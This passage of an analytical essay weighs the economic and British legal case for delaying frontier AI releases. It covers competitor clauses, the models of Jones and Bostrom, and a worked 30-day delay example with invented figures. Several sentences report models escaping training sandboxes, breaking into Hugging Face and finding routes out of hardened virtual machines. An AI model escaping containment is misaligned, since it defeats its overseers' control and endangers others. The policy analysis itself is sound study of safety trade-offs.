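These clauses can be read as an admission that competitive loss is a cost of safety. A company would have no reason to remove a safeguard that cost it nothing, however little good the safeguard did. A rival's release does not make a filter more expensive to run, but it does give customers an alternative. So a company that reserves the right to lower its safeguards when a rival appears is presumably worried about losing customers.

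The reply is that the clauses concern the benefit of a safeguard. Suppose attackers would use a model to cause £10 million of harm a year, and a filter would prevent £9 million of it. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must accept a cost of up to £90 million a year. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no filter, and nine in ten of the blocked attackers switch to it, the filter prevents only £0.9 million of harm a year and the limit falls to £9 million. A filter costing £20 million a year would no longer be compulsory, even though the developer has not counted lost customers as a cost.

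The reply fits OpenAI's wording better. If lost sales were a sufficient reason, OpenAI could lower its safeguards even when this clearly increased the risk, which the clause forbids. The word "meaningfully" does allow some increase, and a company under pressure may find a small one easy to accept. Anthropic also based its 2025 exception on how little risk it would add.

In 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause could itself be dangerous, because less careful developers might take the lead. Under a "reasonably practicable" test, a developer that could prove this danger would subtract it from the benefit of the pause.

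This reasoning does not work well for a model that escapes during training. An attacker blocked by a filter can use another company's model instead, but weaker controls at another laboratory would not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face. A second careless company adds another source of accidents, so containing one's own models remains about as valuable whatever competitors do.

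Competitor clauses can also matter legally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new laws increasingly use company frameworks to hold developers to account. If a framework published under California's SB 53 allows weaker safeguards after a rival's release, the developer can weaken them without violating the framework. OpenAI has a separate document for Californian and EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so an exception in its Preparedness Framework would not necessarily excuse it under those laws.

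A law that required the same delay from every developer would remove much of the competitive loss. If customers cannot get a comparable new model elsewhere, most will use an older one and buy the new one when it arrives, so more of the developer's sales are delayed rather than lost. Without such a law, each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do it alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI made a similar case for joint action by laboratories and governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. British law could only partly impose an equal delay, because many rivals train and run their models abroad.

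### The missing comparison

To measure what was lost through a pause, a researcher would need to know what OpenAI would have released without it, and when. Axios noted that the timing of Astra's release was unclear even before the delay, so outsiders have no planned date from which to count the lost days.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic does not solve the problem, because the two companies have different models, customers and amounts of computing power, and Anthropic was also moving engineers and pausing some work. Epoch's index would not reliably show the effect either, because a company's best score rises in jumps when it releases a model, and one release that happened to go well could hide a loss of half a point.

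The benefit is just as hard to observe. The monitoring that OpenAI expanded over the summer detected September's escape within 15 minutes. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how models testing the new barriers had escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. Nobody knows whether another model would have used these weaknesses, or what damage it would have done.

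Companies could collect better evidence about how delays affect users. Before deciding on a delay, a developer could record its planned launch date and expected sales. If it then released the model in stages, it could choose at random which of its low-risk customers got access first, and compare how much work each group completed and how many customers left. This would give a reasonable estimate of what those customers and the developer lose from a few weeks' wait. It would not show what rivals would have done without the delay, or whether the delay prevented a disaster.

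## Economic estimates and a worked release decision

No company has published a measurement of the cost of delaying a release, but an economist and a philosopher have modelled how much AI progress society should give up for safety. They count gains and losses for everyone alive, while the legal test covers one company and one safety measure.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper, the economist Charles Jones analyzed when faster growth would justify a risk of human extinction. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

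In the simpler of his two models, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a small chance that everyone dies. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. People should keep using the AI as long as

annual chance of extinction × value of a year of life < annual growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of annual consumption. With a 1% chance of extinction, the left side is 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should use the AI. With a 2% chance, it is 12%, and they should never start. Jones calls both chances "completely made up".

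As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to extra spending. With a 1% chance of extinction, they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly the satisfaction from extra money declines. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of satisfaction, but if γ is 2 or more, satisfaction approaches a fixed limit however much income grows.

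| γ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In Jones's second model, people face the risk only once, and AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. They should accept a risk of up to 35% if γ is close to 1, but only 4.9% if it is 2 and 1.9% if it is 3. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% if γ is 2 and 2.6% if it is 3.

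Longer lives make much more difference. If AI also halved the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise to 29% when γ is 2 and 26.5% when it is 3. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra spending does. A developer relying on these higher figures would need evidence that its model will greatly extend people's lives, not just a general promise of economic growth.

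Jones left out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added that option, along with economic growth without advanced AI. This growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, since people who wait still get richer.

Jones's figures can also give a rough cost for a 30-day delay. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, 30 days of growth at 10% a year adds about $330 to annual consumption. If the economy never catches up, this person loses about $13,000 over 40 years. With a life valued at $10 million, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the person's risk of death by more than about 1 in 760. If the economy catches up after a year, the loss is only $330, and a cut of 1 in 30,000 is enough. The risk reduction needed to justify the delay is therefore about 40 times larger if the economy never catches up than if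 it does so after a year.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumed that people will develop advanced AI and asked what they should pay to make it safer. He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP because of a virus with a death rate of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

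Jones's main example starts with a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,400 a year for each American, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Jones gave no weight to future generations, and counting them would raise the best level of spending.

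The result depends heavily on how well the spending works, which nobody knows. Jones's approximate rule is that society should spend nothing if

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to remove that risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. In the main example, the product ξTW is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

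Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain figures. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. When he let the initial risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7%.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending to reduce catastrophic risks, even without special concern for the distant future. Neither result establishes how long a company should hold back a model. Spending on safety research need not delay a launch, and a delay reduces the risk only if somebody uses the time well.

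### How long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) addressed delay directly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considered AI that could cure nearly all diseases and reverse ageing, and counted only the interests of people alive today.

Without such AI, he assumed, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, people would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as

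(1 − chance that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but some people will die before it arrives. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Suppose the risk is 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year, which makes r about 0.105. The best wait is about eight months. If research cuts the risk by 50% a year, it is worth waiting 2.6 years. With even faster research the best wait gets shorter again, because the work is soon done.

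Some of the results depend heavily on the assumptions. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include a case with a 50% risk and research that reduces it by only 0.1% a year. In Bostrom's basic model, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 142 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, an immediate launch is best again. Adding a modest aversion to gambling with one's life makes the best wait 1.9 years.

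The basic model also exaggerates the cost of a short delay. A constant death rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, or about 1 in 500 during a 30-day delay. But Bostrom gives the actual number of deaths as 170,000 a day, which is about 5 million in 30 days, or 1 in 1,600 of the world's population. The model's rate is three times too high for the near future because many people alive today are young and will mostly die decades from now. On the actual figures, a 30-day delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 under the model.

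A more detailed version of the model supports testing a finished system before release. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. In one scenario, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year. The best pause is then 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20%. He advises reaching the capability quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before full use.

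Bostrom also modelled safety tests that a system can pass or fail. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by about two years because good results justify an earlier launch, although the average risk rises by 1.5 percentage points. Testing is useful in the model because the launch decision depends on the results, so a company that would release its product regardless of the results would gain no safety from testing.

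Critics have attacked the decision in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to count only people alive today. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper's support for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that such a narrow view should not guide society's decisions. The reply was that voters and governments already give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now.

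The critics have a point, because extinction would also prevent all future lives, and no medical benefit to the present generation would make up for that. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving the work to less careful developers.

### Why the law gives different answers

Jones and Bostrom look for the best result for society. A developer under the "reasonably practicable" test has to answer a narrower question, whether the cost of one measure is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. The answers differ for four main reasons.

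The disproportion factor makes the law require more safety. In Jones's main example, society stops spending when another dollar would buy only a dollar's worth of safety. Multiplying the benefit of safety in his formula by 10 raises the best amount to spend from 15.8% of GDP to about 40%, but reduces the risk only a little further, from 0.67% to 0.53%.

HSE's rules also favour safety because they let a developer count only its own losses, whereas Jones counts everyone's lost consumption.

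The law also treats deaths from existing causes differently from Bostrom, who counts people who die while waiting for a cure as a cost of delay. A developer probably could not count those deaths under the legal test, because its delay creates no new danger.

The tolerability limit, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for members of the public, can rule out a risk that is worth taking under these models. For example, under Jones's second model, a risk of up to 1.9% is worth taking when γ is 3 and AI raises growth to 10% but does not lengthen lives. That is 190 times the limit if the whole risk falls within a single year.

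A developer acting only in its own interests would probably take more risk than society would want or the law would allow. Jones notes that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities", meaning effects that fall on other people rather than on the companies. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that selfish actors should take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity as a whole, even if they want to survive.

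According to HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, a fatal accident at work costs society about £2.26 million, but only £111,200 falls on the employer. An employer that considered only its own costs would therefore undervalue the death by a factor of about 20. With a factor of 10, the legal test makes the employer act as if the death cost £22.6 million.

The British government uses a method closer to Jones's when it designs policy. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) tells officials to consider the total cost to government, business and society, but adds that this does not replace the tests in existing law. A minister considering a compulsory 30-day delay for every new AI model would therefore count what users lose, but a court deciding whether the existing duty required one company to wait probably would not.

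### A 30-day delay

The following decision and its figures are invented. A company has finished a model and could release it today. Its safety team wants another 30 days to check whether the model could help someone cause a disaster, such as a poisoned water supply.

| Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster over the model's life, without more testing | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths in the disaster | 10,000 |
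| Effect of the testing | Halves the chance |
| Value of preventing a fatality | £2 million |
| Disproportion factor | 10 |
| Cost of the testing | £1 million |
| Developer's income affected by the delay, after running costs | £50 million |
| Value to users of 30 days' use, beyond what they pay | £200 million |

A 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths equals one expected death. Halving the chance prevents 0.5 expected deaths, worth £1 million at £2 million per death. A disproportion factor of 10 raises this to £10 million, the most the developer could have to give up. Whether the developer must delay release depends on which losses from the delay count as costs.

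| Costs counted | Total | Must the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, and interest on late income | £1.33 million | Yes |
| Testing and lost income | £51 million | No |
| Testing, lost income and users' losses | £251 million | No |

In the first row, customers wait and the developer earns the £50 million 30 days later. At 8% a year, the interest is £50 million × 0.08 × 30/365, or £0.33 million. In the second row, the developer never earns the £50 million, perhaps because a newer model will replace this one on a fixed date. The third row goes beyond HSE's rules by adding what users lose.

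Most real delays would fall between the first two rows, with some customers waiting and others leaving. The total reaches £10 million when the developer permanently loses about £8.7 million, or 17% of the affected income. The developer must therefore wait if it expects to lose 10%, but not if it expects to lose 30%. To refuse the delay, it would need good evidence about how many customers would leave permanently.

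The delay might also push back all the model's income. If that income is £50 million a month for a year, the interest on the £600 million comes to about £3.9 million. Adding the cost of testing brings the total to £4.9 million, so the developer still has to wait.

Users' losses can be temporary too. If the developer and its users both recover everything after 30 days, the interest on their combined £250 million is about £1.6 million, and the total cost is £2.6 million. The developer must then wait even if users' losses count. But if users permanently lose more than about 4% of their £200 million, counting those losses is enough to excuse the developer from waiting.

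### The break-even points

HM Treasury uses the term "switching value" for the point at which a decision changes. Here, it is the number of expected deaths the testing must prevent before the developer has to wait:

expected deaths = cost / (disproportion factor × value of preventing a fatality)

With a factor of 10 and a value of £2 million, the cost is divided by £20 million. The table also gives results for a factor of 1, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

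| Costs counted | Break-even, factor of 10 | Break-even, factor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, and interest on late income | 0.07 deaths | 0.7 deaths |
| Testing and lost income | 2.6 deaths | 25.5 deaths |
| Testing, lost income and users' losses | 12.6 deaths | 125.5 deaths |

The testing prevents 0.5 expected deaths, which is well above the first break-even point with a factor of 10 but below it with a factor of 1. If Parliament or the courts replaced gross disproportion with a simple balance, this developer could release the model immediately, even if testing would only delay its income.

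The break-even points also show how effective the testing must be to justify the delay. If the delay only postpones the income, the developer has to wait even if the testing has a 7% chance of preventing the disaster. If the income is lost, even perfect testing would not justify the delay, because it could prevent only one expected death and the break-even point is 2.6 expected deaths.

The round figure of £2 million is slightly below the official value for a fatal injury, which HSE updated in November 2026 to £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 represents the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. Using the official figure raises the developer's limit from £10 million to £11.3 million and lowers the three break-even points to about 0.06, 2.3 and 11.1 deaths, but it doesn't change any of the answers.

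HSE recommends checking how much a result depends on such values. Here, the developer would have to accept a permanent loss of income only if the value of a life were more than five times as high. The chance of a disaster is a much larger source of uncertainty.

### A different probability or a larger disaster

If the chance of a disaster is ten times higher, the limit is also ten times higher. The next table gives the limit for three probabilities and two sizes of disaster, assuming that the testing halves the chance.

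| Chance of a disaster | Limit for 10,000 deaths | Limit for 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £100 million | £100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | £10 million | £10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | £1 million | £1 billion |

With a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the developer must wait even if it loses the whole £50 million, unless the users' losses also count. With a 1 in 100,000 chance, it need not wait under any of the three rules, because even the smallest cost, £1.33 million, exceeds the limit. Safety teams could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the probability of an attack that has never happened.

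The calculation might not apply if the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. HSE's proposed limit for major industrial accidents is 1 in 5,000 a year. If a regulator applied that limit to AI and the disaster could happen within a year, the developer could not release the model, however much the delay cost. The 30 days of testing would reduce the chance to 1 in 2,000, which is still above the limit, so the developer would then need further safeguards.

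When 10 million lives are at stake, the choice of counting rule no longer changes the decision. At the original probability of 1 in 10,000, the testing prevents 500 expected deaths, far above all the break-even points. Even with a factor of 1, the benefit is £1 billion, about four times the total cost of £251 million. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to wait under every rule unless the chance of disaster was below about 1 in 400,000.

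A proper assessment would include disasters of several sizes, and the largest could decide the result even if it was very unlikely. Suppose there is also a 1 in a million chance that the model helps to cause 10 million deaths, and the testing halves that chance too. This prevents another 5 expected deaths and raises the limit from £10 million to £110 million. The developer would then have to wait even if it lost all the income. Leaving out the larger disaster as too unlikely would reverse the answer.

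This also encourages both sides to argue about numbers that nobody can check. A developer could dismiss the larger disaster as fanciful, while a regulator could justify almost any delay by imagining a bigger one. HM Treasury tells officials to present a range of results and state their main assumptions clearly. Here, the developer could publish its probability for each size of disaster, so that outsiders could see which one determines the result.

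### Users who can turn to a rival

The users' loss of £200 million assumes that they have no good substitute. If a rival already sells a model that gives them 90% of the same value, their loss from a 30-day delay is £20 million.

However, the developer may lose more when there is a rival model, because its customers can buy that instead. The delay would cost the developer £1.33 million if there were no rival and most customers waited, but £51 million if they all bought a rival's model. The legal test could therefore require the delay when users have no alternative but not when they have a good one, even though the delay harms users much less in the second case.

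An economist would not count the £50 million of lost income as a loss to society if the rival earns it instead, with similar running costs, because the money has moved from one company to another. The total loss is then the £1 million of testing plus the users' £20 million.

| Situation | Developer's own cost | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| No rival, and customers wait | £1.33 million | Up to £201 million |
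| Good rival, and customers switch | £51 million | £21 million |

The £201 million is an upper limit because users who wait may recover much of what they lose. A rival reduces the cost to society but increases the developer's own cost. A law that counted users' losses but ignored the rival's gain would overstate the cost of the delay, because it would add the £50 million to the users' £20 million.

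When a rival offers a good model, counting all of society's costs and gains lowers the break-even point from 2.6 expected deaths to about 1.05. That is still more than the 0.5 deaths the testing prevents, so the developer need not wait. The rival's model would have to offer about 95.5% of the value for society's cost to fall to the £10 million limit.

Attackers may also switch to the rival's model, which reduces the benefit of the delay. If nine in ten did, the testing would prevent only 0.05 expected deaths and the limit would fall to £1 million. The developer would then not have to wait, even if its income were only delayed. But if the rival has already done similar tests and fixed what it found, the rival's customers get most of the value and attackers get little help.

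The rival may also be working on something better. Bostrom observes that when the leading developer pauses alone, the pause naturally ends once competitors catch up. He estimates that any current lead is a few months at most. A 30-day delay might fit within such a lead, but a developer that delayed every model that long could soon fall behind.

A partial release may avoid the choice. Suppose the disaster could happen only if the model can search the scientific literature and plan laboratory work, and customers who need those features account for 15% of the £50 million. The developer could delay those features for 30 days and release everything else immediately. Even if it lost all the income from those customers, the cost would be £7.5 million plus £1 million for testing. The £8.5 million total is below the £10 million limit, so the developer would have to delay those features, although it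 could refuse to delay the whole model.
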